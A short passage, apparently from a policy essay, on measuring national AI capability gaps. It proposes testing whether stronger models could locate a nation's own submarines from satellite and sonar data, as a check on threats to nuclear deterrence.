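Sytsma recommends tracking both the size of the gap and what drives it, including how fast the leader deploys AI, how much it invests in hardware and how much its models improve through use. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how many tokens of a given quality a country's computers can produce, and how quickly its government could redirect that capacity to national purposes in an emergency.

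Finding submarines is the hardest part of the military route, and France or Britain could test it on its own submarines, since it knows where they are. Analysts who had not been told a submarine's position would search the same satellite and sonar data with the national model and with the strongest model they could run in a sealed data centre. If neither model found the submarine, the sensors would probably be the limiting factor, and a better model would not yet threaten the deterrent. If only the stronger model found it, the navy would have to change how it hides its submarines before a rival with similar data ran the same search.
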